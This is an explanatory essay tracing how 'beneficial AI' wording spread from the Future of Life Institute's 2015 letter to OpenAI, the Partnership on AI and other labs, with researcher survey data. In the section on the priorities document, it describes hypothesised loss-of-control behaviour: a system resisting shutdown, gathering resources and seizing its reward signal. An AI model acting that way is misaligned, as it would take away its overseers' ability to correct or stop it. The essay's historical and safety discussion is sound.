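# How "beneficial AI" language spread to AI companies, and whether it weakened talk of safety

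## What "beneficial AI" meant in 2015

"Beneficial AI" means artificial intelligence developed to benefit humanity. The phrase spread after January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in favour of research on "robust and beneficial" AI. FLI had opened only in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. Thousands of people signed the letter. Over the next few years, OpenAI and other companies put similar words into their founding statements.

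Some people who follow the field credit the phrase "beneficial AI" with making the dangers of AI respectable to study. Others think it let companies talk about benefits when they should have been talking about dangers. Both views depend on what the phrase's first promoters meant by "beneficial", and they used the word in more than one way.

### The vocabulary before 2015

The worry behind the letter predates it by decades. In the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion". In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularised the term "friendly AI" for a very capable system whose goals stay favourable to people. The reading list in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential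 Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) includes Good's paper and later work by Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom's term was "existential risk", meaning a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future. It is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm on a very large scale. "AI safety" was a broader and drier term for research and practice meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of control.

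In 2014 these ideas reached the newspapers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued that people might be unable to control machines far more intelligent than themselves. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) said the book and some remarks by famous non-specialists had "the media buzzing". In October 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that its developers were "summoning the demon", as the University of Georgia AI Institute's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) reported. The physicist Stephen Hawking thought that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Bill Gates did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015) cited both remarks and countered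 them with the views of experts.

Many AI researchers found this exasperating. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub in November 2014, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that worry about intentionally evil AI was "pure fear mongering". He argued mostly that the machines of the day could do very little. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances, could sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but it gave a machine no goals and no grasp of what a cat is. The Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner from his former company, could not tell a person from any other obstacle. Brooks expected it would take centuries to build a machine that could outwit people. He also cited a review of 95 past forecasts of human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else.

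The argument about timing was serious in 2014. The argument about malevolence attacked a claim that Bostrom's case did not depend on. He was concerned that a competent machine might pursue a badly specified goal, and such a machine need not wish anybody harm.

Some AI researchers were also irritated by who was warning about AI. In January 2015, Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a former president, published a response, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. It mentioned "luminaries" speaking about threats to humanity, but spent most of its opening on search engines, translation and hospital software. Later that year, their *Rise of Concerns about AI* observed that the prominent people raising the alarm came mostly from outside computer science. It added that an intelligence explosion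 ran counter to what the field knew about the computational limits on learning and reasoning.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

FLI held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people came, including AI researchers, company leaders, economists, lawyers and ethicists, according to FLI's own newsletter (Conn 2015, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*). The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. In his book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads FLI, later wrote that the aim was to move the conversation about AI safety "from worrying to working" (quoted in the study guide SuperSummary). He wanted people to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start at once.

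The programme fits that description. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four themed sessions: the economic impact of AI, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Existential risk therefore had one session in four, the one on the intelligence explosion. Bostrom and Musk spoke in that session, and Yudkowsky sat on its panel with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. The organisers still used the older vocabulary, and their questions for the session included whether "friendly AI" was possible. The event's official title was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", but the institute calls it an AI safety conference on its web page.

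The letter contains none of the older vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced it on 11 January in Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter is short and has the same title as the longer document attached to it, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

The signatories noted that researchers had made real progress in speech recognition, image classification, translation and self-driving cars by building agents that make good decisions. Once such work leaves the laboratory and earns money, even a small improvement is worth a great deal, which attracts more investment and leads to further improvement. The signatories therefore thought AI's effect on society would probably grow. They considered the possible gains huge, because everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, and they called an end to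 disease and poverty "not unfathomable". Given AI's potential, they concluded, researchers should learn how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls".

AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning that a better learning algorithm is better whatever anyone uses it for. The signatories wanted researchers to work on what society gains from AI as well as on making AI more capable. They recommended research to keep increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

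The body of the letter uses "benefit" or "beneficial" six times and "pitfalls" once. It never uses "risk", "danger", "safety" or "superintelligence". A reader who knew nothing about Bostrom or MIRI could have finished the letter without learning that anyone feared for humanity's survival.

That probably helps to explain who signed. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which supported the conference. *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's journal, printed the letter that winter, again under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with nearly 7,000 signatures and the earliest names in order. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, comes first, followed by Dietterich and Horvitz. DeepMind's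 three co-founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, are sixth to eighth. Other early signatories from industry were Yann LeCun of Facebook, Peter Norvig and Geoffrey Hinton of Google, Guruduth Banavar of IBM, and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, who co-founded OpenAI later in 2015. Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed too.

Signing the letter did not mean agreeing with Musk. At the end of January, a journalist set out to rebut what Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) called the "A.I. panic of 2015", and interviewed LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the start-up Vicarious. All four were among the letter's earliest signatories. LeCun thought Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons was both exaggerated and misinterpreted.

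Meanwhile, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed existential risk from AI for years, greeted the conference with delight. In *Slides online from The Future of AI*, the user looked forward to another extraordinary year for "AI risk concerns going mainstream". So people who thought superintelligence a distraction and people who thought it the most important problem in the world signed the same letter, even though it did not settle their disagreement.

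Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants soon afterwards. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, he did so because "AI safety is important" and he wanted to support research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity". He seems to have treated these as one reason. FLI similarly described an AI safety grants programme as a way to carry out research for beneficial AI. It also credits the conference with bringing safety to the attention of researchers who had barely considered it.

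### Which risks the priorities document names

The end of the attached document is much franker about danger than the letter is. In the final version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) also define their terms more precisely than the letter does. They write that AI should be beneficial to society and robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed".

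They put short-term priorities first. Economics opens the list, with unemployment, inequality and the possibility that the losses fall unevenly by race, class and gender. Law and ethics follow: liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists. Much of this would now go under the name of AI ethics, meaning work on fairness, privacy, accountability and other social effects of AI. Only then do the authors reach the engineering of reliable systems, which they divide into four problems:

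- **Verification:** did I build the system right?
- **Validity:** did I build the right system?
- **Security:** can outsiders manipulate it?
- **Control:** if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" shows most clearly what it means by "beneficial" in its discussion of validity. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still "fail to be a beneficial agent" if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements are the wrong ones. The paper illustrates wrong requirements with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. The paper concedes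 that no proof can catch this kind of mistake, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check the requirements against.

Long-term priorities take up roughly a third of the text, under the same four headings. The paper justifies them by analogy with home insurance. A modest investment is warranted if the chance that AI surpasses people at most cognitive tasks is more than negligible, even if it isn't high. The paper then covers harder versions of the earlier problems. Nobody can write down human values in full, and a capable system that learns from rewards may seize control of the reward signal.

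Loss of control comes last. A system that selects the actions best suited to finishing its task has a reason to avoid anything that would prevent it from finishing, including being switched off. For similar reasons, it may gather resources that are useful for almost any goal. Russell and his co-authors therefore recommend work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction or shutdown. They discuss superintelligence and the intelligence explosion only after this. Their strongest words on the subject are quoted from the outline of a Stanford study, which raised the possibility of superintelligent systems that "would threaten humanity". They also quote an AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

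This order runs from near to far and from familiar to strange, which is a normal way to arrange a research agenda, but it also leaves the subject most likely to annoy AI researchers until the final page. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) knew about the annoyance, as a change between versions shows. The January version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* ended with the hope that AI would remain robust, beneficial and "aligned with human interests". The closing paragraph of the final version instead rejects the label "anti-AI", which people had attached to the agenda in the meantime.

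Dietterich and Horvitz ranked the risks similarly. In their October article, they urged colleagues to keep studying loss of control, even if they judged the danger slight and remote, but thought it more important to work intensely on near-term problems such as software bugs, cyberattacks and systems that take instructions too literally. Since both had signed the letter, this is good evidence that a signatory could sincerely support "robust and beneficial" AI and still give catastrophic risk a low priority.

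### Asilomar and the two readings

In January 2017, FLI held a second conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar in California, where participants worked out 23 principles. The first of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that AI research should aim at "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The word "robust" no longer appears alongside "beneficial" there, but it does appear in the second principle, on research funding. The sixth principle covers safety. Catastrophic and existential risks do not come up until the twenty-first, which calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact".

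In *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2017) gave FLI's view that all the other principles derive from the first. The experts Conn interviewed were less sure what the first principle meant. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that "beneficial" means different things to different people, and that it is rare to benefit everybody. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, loved the word for that reason, because people who use it have to say who benefits and what they are putting first. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy focused on superintelligence, arguing that only a system aligned with human goals could bring the gains and "avoid existential catastrophe".

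Yampolskiy's reading is one of two that the 2015 texts support. On this reading, AI must be safe to be beneficial, so a system that people cannot control is not beneficial, whatever else it does for them. The vacuum cleaner passage and the definition of "robust" as guaranteed benefit both support this reading. Tegmark clearly held this view. In *Life 3.0* he compared humanity to ants whose anthill is where engineers want to build a hydroelectric dam, and wrote that the beneficial-AI movement wants to keep humanity out of the ants' position.

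The other reading is that AI brings both benefits and risks, and that the task is to get as much benefit as possible with as little risk as possible. The letter's words "benefits" and "pitfalls" suggest this reading, as does the priorities document's discussion of policies that let people enjoy the benefits "while risks are minimized". An article from the week of the letter, on the site of the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, contains both readings within a few paragraphs. It discusses making the most of the positives while minimising the negatives, and then how to design systems with limits "that guarantee only safe actions".

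The difference hardly matters for most products, but it matters for a system that would cure diseases and also carry a small chance of catastrophe. If safety is a condition, nobody should call that system beneficial until its developers have dealt with the chance of catastrophe. If a system only needs benefits that outweigh its risks, the cures may already outweigh the danger, and the developers may go ahead. FLI was not entirely consistent on this point. In 2015 it used "robust" to mean that the benefits were guaranteed, but by December 2017, when it invited applications for a new round of grants, it used the word to mean that they were "somewhat guaranteed". A company that adopted the word "beneficial" without "robust" did not have to say which meaning it intended.

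## How benefit wording entered OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and other laboratories

OpenAI adopted the word "benefit" eleven months after the open letter, but left out "robust". When it opened in December 2015, its stated goal was to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Elon Musk drafted that sentence. His later lawsuit against OpenAI made public the emails in which he and his co-founders worked on it, so outsiders can follow the drafting almost day by day.

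### OpenAI's drafts

The correspondence begins on 25 May 2015, when Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit.

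By 24 June Altman had a plan, which is among the trial exhibits in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman described as the distributed version of the future "that seems the safest". He added that "safety should be a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide unclear cases. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

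Altman tried to turn the safety requirement into rules. In October he proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. In his reply, Musk criticised the laboratory's ties to Y Combinator and the way it would pay staff, but did not comment on the consent rule.

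In November, Musk said he would give the project his time because, if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he ought to act on that belief. In the same exchange, he said he wanted a name for the project that was not "too ominous", and he disliked any allusion to the Turing test because it might suggest replacing humans.

On 22 November Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's first chief technology officer, sent Musk a draft of the announcement. He wrote that it mattered most that "our messaging appeals to the research community", or at least to the part of it that they wanted to hire. He hoped to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning" rather than any one company winning. Musk wanted the text to appeal more to the general public, because he saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed".

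On 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs and commented that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent". The draft contains the sentence about benefiting humanity as a whole, then calls for spreading AI "as broadly as possible" so that its power would not be overly concentrated. Altman replied about an hour later with a revision that kept the goal word for word and tightened the rest. Neither draft mentions safety, risk or danger.

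*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the text that OpenAI published on 11 December. By then the opening called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Musk and Altman had set no limit on how widely to spread the technology, but the word "safely" made safety the limit. It is unclear who added it. Further down, the announcement acknowledged that human-level AI could do society as much damage as good "if built or used incorrectly". That sentence may not have been new, since the drafts of 8 December covered only the opening. Musk's phrase "existential threat" was left out of the announcement.

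### What OpenAI's founders meant by benefit

OpenAI also became a legal entity on 8 December. Two years later, it registered as a charity in California and attached its founding documents to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate of incorporation, OpenAI's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology "will benefit the public", OpenAI would seek to open-source it "when applicable", and nobody would make a private gain. The certificate filed that day does not mention safety. Field attributes to it a longer clause about artificial general intelligence and its safe development, but that wording probably comes from a later amendment.

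The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, cover elections, meetings, committees and indemnities over eleven pages. They omit Altman's consent rule. This omission seems more significant than any adjective in the press release, because the rule would have given the board a veto. OpenAI did mention safety when describing its activities on the registration form, writing that it wanted "to help the world build safe AI technology".

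In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the court redacted, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director, replied privately that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the moment, at least for recruitment.

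In March Brockman drafted answers for a *Wired* fact-checker and showed them to Musk. He called extending individual human wills the most promising path to "ensuring AI remains beneficial". He reasoned that if many agents had about the same capabilities, together they could restrain any bad actor. Brockman therefore counted safety as part of benefit, as Tegmark and Yampolskiy did, but he was concerned with a different danger. The engineering problems in FLI's priorities document included badly specified goals and loss of control, while OpenAI's founders wrote more about who would own the technology. Musk complained of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Spreading AI widely might stop one company from dominating the world, but it would not make a badly specified system safe, and it would give more people copies of that system.

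### The Partnership on AI's tenets

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced a nonprofit called the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. It published eight principles, Partnership on AI's *Tenets*. In shortened form, members agree to:

1. try to make AI "benefit and empower as many people as possible";
2. educate the public and listen to it;
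3. support open research on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications;
4. make AI research accountable to a broad range of stakeholders;
5. involve the businesses that use AI;
6. "maximize the benefits and address the potential challenges" of AI;
7. make AI systems understandable to people;
8. build a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

The words "safe", "safety", "risk" and "danger" do not appear in the full text. The sixth tenet comes closest. Its five commitments include ensuring that AI is "robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints", and opposing uses that would violate international conventions or human rights while promoting "safeguards and technologies that do no harm". A good deal of safety work could fit under those phrases. But the tenet treats benefits and challenges as separate matters, which is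 the weaker of the two readings of "beneficial" that FLI's texts allowed.

Later editing does not explain the missing word. Shortlist's *Google, Facebook and fellow tech giants unite to decide Artificial Intelligence ethics* quoted several tenets at the launch, and they match the later page. Horvitz and Suleyman's *Partnership on AI* (2017), a full copy of the Partnership's site from the following spring, also matches, except for the spelling of "dialogue" and the line that introduces the list. The opening phrase has lasted too. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still describes the organisation's aim as AI that will "benefit and empower as many people as possible".

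The Partnership's founders plainly had no objection to the word "safety", but they left it out of the launch press release and the tenets, the two texts that most people would see. The press release, which TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reprinted, promised work on the "trustworthiness, reliability and robustness" of AI. By April 2017 the corresponding list on the website had added "containment" and "safety". Containment, a term used a lot by people who worry about loss of control, means keeping a system from acting outside the limits its operators set. In their welcome message on the same site, Horvitz and Suleyman, the founding co-chairs, put safety first among the public's concerns. Horvitz also named safety in his founding statement, at the end of a list that began with ethics and privacy.

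The Partnership also set up a separate safety programme. In May 2017 Data & Society, a research institute that was joining the Partnership, listed seven "thematic pillars" for its work, beginning with "Safety-Critical AI" (Data & Society, 2017). Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill somebody. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told Congress in written testimony that the pillar concerned areas such as healthcare and transport, and that AI tools which replace human decisions must be "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect (Lyons, 2018). Lyons did not mention catastrophic risk.

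The pillar was still broad enough for Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which joined in the same month to work on it. The headline of Oxford Martin School's announcement, *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017), presented safety as the whole Partnership's purpose. The working group on safety-critical AI first met on 24 May 2018, twenty months after the Partnership's launch, according to Partnership on AI's *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco* (2018). Its remit ranged from the behaviour of AI systems in uncertain or hostile environments to the "longer-term need" for ways of building safe AI.

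### Why the companies founded the Partnership

On the day the Partnership on AI launched, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft told reporters that recent hyperbole about AI's threats amounted to an "echo chamber of anxiety" and had helped push him and his colleagues to act (Statt, *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, The Verge). Statt added that government regulation was "looming". Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, also thought that the companies wanted to defuse public concern. He considered fear for jobs rational, but fear of robots ruling the earth irrational or at least premature. New Savanna's *High tech partnership to ease public anxiety about computers and robots* (2016) quoted a *New York Times* passage suggesting that the Partnership might "ease corporate anxiety" about regulation.

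Public anxiety is the better supported of these two motives, because Horvitz named it himself, while journalists inferred the wish to avoid regulation. The companies said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments, and Horvitz was open to working with public agencies.

Horvitz had also studied this anxiety with Ethan Fast of Stanford. They analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles on AI and found that the coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic since 2009, as Xconomy reported in *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had still grown. Since the coverage was mostly optimistic, Horvitz was probably referring to the loss-of-control stories in particular when he described an echo chamber of anxiety. He wrote in *AI, People, and Society*, an editorial for *Science*, that fears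 of superintelligence were "echoing themes from age-old stories", and contrasted them with nearer-term problems. He therefore had no need to use milder language to hide a fear of catastrophe.

The founders of the Partnership on AI had further reasons for creating it. Horvitz told Xconomy that research on AI's social and ethical effects had not kept pace with the technology. Guruduth Banavar of IBM recalled that the companies had talked informally about such a group "for many years", according to WGBH's *Tech Giants Team Up to Tackle the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Ralf Herbrich, who represented Amazon, hoped to "improve customer trust and benefit society".

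### DeepMind, Google and Anthropic

In its early years DeepMind usually described its aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, a slogan that mentioned neither benefit nor safety. At the Partnership's launch, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote of advancing the field in an ethical way "that benefits people and society" (Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*). DeepMind's later mission statements speak of benefiting humanity. Suleyman's post did not mention safety, but for DeepMind, at least, that omission is poor evidence about the research, because the company was working on safety. The Future of Humanity Institute had written papers with groups like DeepMind on how to stop a learning system from resisting human interruption.

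Google's *AI Principles*, published in June 2018, list social benefit first, avoiding unfair bias second and safety third.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh. Its stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has also described itself as an AI safety company from the beginning. A company can therefore define its mission in terms of "benefit" and still make safety its main selling point.

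### Did the wording come from FLI?

The case for FLI's influence rests on personal connections. Musk signed the open letter in January 2015, gave FLI $10 million, and wrote OpenAI's sentence about benefiting humanity that December. Sutskever and all three founders of DeepMind had also signed. Of the five company representatives who launched the Partnership, Horvitz, Suleyman and Yann LeCun of Facebook were early signatories. A fourth, Francesca Rossi of IBM, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, as Conn (2016) pointed out in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*. These people had certainly seen the phrase "robust and beneficial" before they wrote their own texts.

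None of OpenAI's announcement, the emails about its drafting, the Partnership's press release or DeepMind's post mentions FLI. Lyons traced the Partnership to "leading technologists" who saw a need for best practices. FLI had good reason to claim some credit, but it reprinted OpenAI's announcement without comment. In Conn's report on the Partnership's launch, the word "safe" appeared in the headline but not in the statements below it.

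"Benefit" is also a common word, and the founders had reasons to use it that were unrelated to FLI. Charity law is enough to explain the wording of OpenAI's certificate, though not the grander "humanity as a whole" in the press release. An American organisation that wants exemption from income tax as a charity must serve a public purpose and keep its earnings out of private hands, so a lawyer would have written something about public benefit in any case. Public benefit corporations such as Anthropic face a similar legal requirement.

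Recruitment helps explain why OpenAI wanted an inspiring goal. Musk's draft admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the goal would matter most "to the best in the field". The mission had to make up some of the difference. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the whole OpenAI team. He reported people saying that DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. However, a goal about preventing catastrophe might have inspired some of the same people.

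Public relations best explains the Partnership on AI's benefit wording. The founders wanted to reassure people, and a list of tenets about danger would have been a poor way to do that.

The companies may also have learned the wording from one another. In September 2016 Microsoft was negotiating to supply OpenAI with cheap computing power, and was in charge of drafting the terms. The draft, dated less than two weeks before the Partnership's launch, describes OpenAI as working on deep learning "in such a way as to benefit humanity".

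FLI probably helped to make the word "beneficial" familiar and comfortable among a small group of people, and each organisation then used it for its own purposes. The documents do not establish that the companies took their wording from the letter. Horvitz's case shows why its influence is hard to trace. He signed the letter in 2015, but he had organised a study of superintelligence as president of the AAAI in 2009, five years before FLI existed.

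In at least one case, wording seems to have passed from the Partnership on AI to FLI rather than the reverse. The fourteenth of FLI's Asilomar principles, from January 2017, is that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible" (quoted in Conn, *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, 2018). The Partnership had published almost exactly those words as its first tenet four months earlier. The fourth Asilomar principle, on "cooperation, trust, and transparency", also closely resembles the Partnership's eighth tenet. FLI's organisers began by reviewing existing reports and distilling them into a list, according to Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They did not name the Partnership among their sources, but coincidence seems unlikely. By May 2017 a reporter had also noticed a resemblance, writing in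 Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* that several of the Partnership's new pillars "hew closely" to the Asilomar principles.

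## Whether the phrase made safety research respectable and joined it to AI ethics

In 2014 an AI researcher who called for safety research could seem to be accusing colleagues of building something dangerous. The phrase "beneficial AI" let researchers support making AI good for society, and work on shutdown or badly specified goals as part of that, without conceding that the field threatened anyone. Sandberg (2015), who signed the open letter, granted in *Artificial intelligence* that calling for such an agreeable goal might seem odd: "who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial?" Sandberg answered that the field had traditionally put its effort elsewhere.

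In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute explained why this approach might work. He used "beneficial AI" as shorthand for AI that is both safe and good for society, and asked how to get researchers to build it. Extrinsic measures, such as regulations and financial incentives, push researchers from outside, usually on the assumption that they would rather do something else. Intrinsic measures make them want to build beneficial AI. Most earlier proposals were extrinsic, but Baum thought intrinsic measures mattered at least as much, because people's reactions to a rule can determine whether it succeeds. Dog owners mostly obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs, although the police rarely enforce them. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags in protest.

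Baum's intrinsic measures include respected messengers, appealing ways of framing a message, and new social norms. The open letter had all of these, with Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz at the top of the list of signatories. Baum also suggested stigmatising AI that is not beneficial, which the letter's organisers carefully avoided. There was little research on promoting beneficial AI, so Baum argued from other fields, such as environmental protection. FLI partly funded the work. The paper makes it plausible that such measures work, but it doesn't test them on AI researchers.

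### What FLI claimed for its conference

FLI thinks the approach worked. In its newsletter at the end of 2015, Conn wrote that "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety" before the Puerto Rico conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end.

FLI was judging its own work for readers who supported it. The first half of the claim is probably true. The second half is weaker evidence than it sounds, because FLI chose the guests, several of whom had worried about AI for years, and asked them to sign a letter that did not mention danger. Nobody seems to have surveyed the guests before and after.

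The friendly wording did not satisfy every critic, either. In December 2015, Russell and Tegmark (2015) published *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, a reply to Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, who had described the new interest in safety as "Luddite-induced paranoia". Atkinson was not an AI researcher, so his view is weak evidence of opinion inside the field. But Baum (2016) still found AI experts divided in October 2016, with one group dismissing the fear of superintelligence as speculative and premature. Russell also did not limit himself to the milder phrase. When the AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained about news coverage of long-term risks, Russell and Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review under the headline *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

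### New names and new research

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the language of "beneficial AI" and of safety side by side. *AI Activities* (2015), a list that FLI updated for years, records that Musk gave $10 million "to keep AI beneficial" and lists the researchers who received the money under "AI Safety Research". In 2018 Musk gave another $2 million "to keep AGI beneficial", for what the same entry calls a second round of AI safety grants. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

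FLI's conferences changed their names in a similar way, from "The Future of AI" in 2015 to "Beneficial AI" in 2017 and "Beneficial AGI" in 2019. The 2019 name kept the pleasant adjective but replaced "AI" with "AGI", which is closer to the machines Bostrom had written about. FLI would probably not have put AGI in the title if it had been using "beneficial" to avoid that subject.

Russell's later work also raised the old worry while using the new phrase. The abstract of *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites Alan Turing's prediction that people would eventually lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Russell thought Turing was right to be concerned but wrong to think that "doom is inevitable". He proposed a machine that is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to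 do so is evidence that it has misunderstood them. This new technical programme was meant to supply the formal definition of "beneficial" that FLI's priorities document had acknowledged was missing.

The grants paid for new work too. FLI received nearly 300 applications and gave about $7 million to 37 teams in the first round, though some of those teams might have done similar research anyway.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that yearly output had grown since 2016. Sorted by the kind of risk they addressed, the largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, which can make a classifier fail. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", the category that contains work on whether a system will accept correction. Most of this growth was therefore in the engineering of reliable systems, which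 researchers had never found embarrassing. The review understates work on loss of control because it mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of that work appears. Its search terms also included "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" was an ordinary term in machine learning long before FLI borrowed it.

### What researchers said in surveys

The best evidence about researchers' opinions comes from a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her co-authors ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences and asked whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority than it does now. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give the share who answered "more" or "much more":

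| Year | People who answered | Wanted more safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

The rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be a sampling accident, but the last two points could easily be one. The rise may even understate how much researchers' views changed. The question is about priority relative to current effort, which was growing, so a researcher whose ideal amount of safety research stayed the same would have become less likely to answer "more".

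The series begins the year after the open letter, so it cannot show what researchers thought before the Puerto Rico conference. A rise over the following six years could also have many causes.

The answers also depend on how the survey defined safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) prints the full question, which defines it as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI. The question's four examples include research on long-term existential risks and policy research on "how to maximize the public benefits of AI". This is close to FLI's broad sense of "beneficial", so a researcher with no interest in superintelligence could sincerely answer "much more". About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, and those who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

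Some of the other answers fit the respectability story rather well. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction. Support for safety research therefore grew without the typical researcher becoming more afraid of catastrophe. But researchers became less hopeful, with the median chance of an extremely good outcome falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. They also came to rate Russell's problem, that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want, as more important.

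Many researchers seem to have approved of safety research while thinking poorly of the public worry about AI. In 2023, 55% of researchers surveyed thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% the year before.

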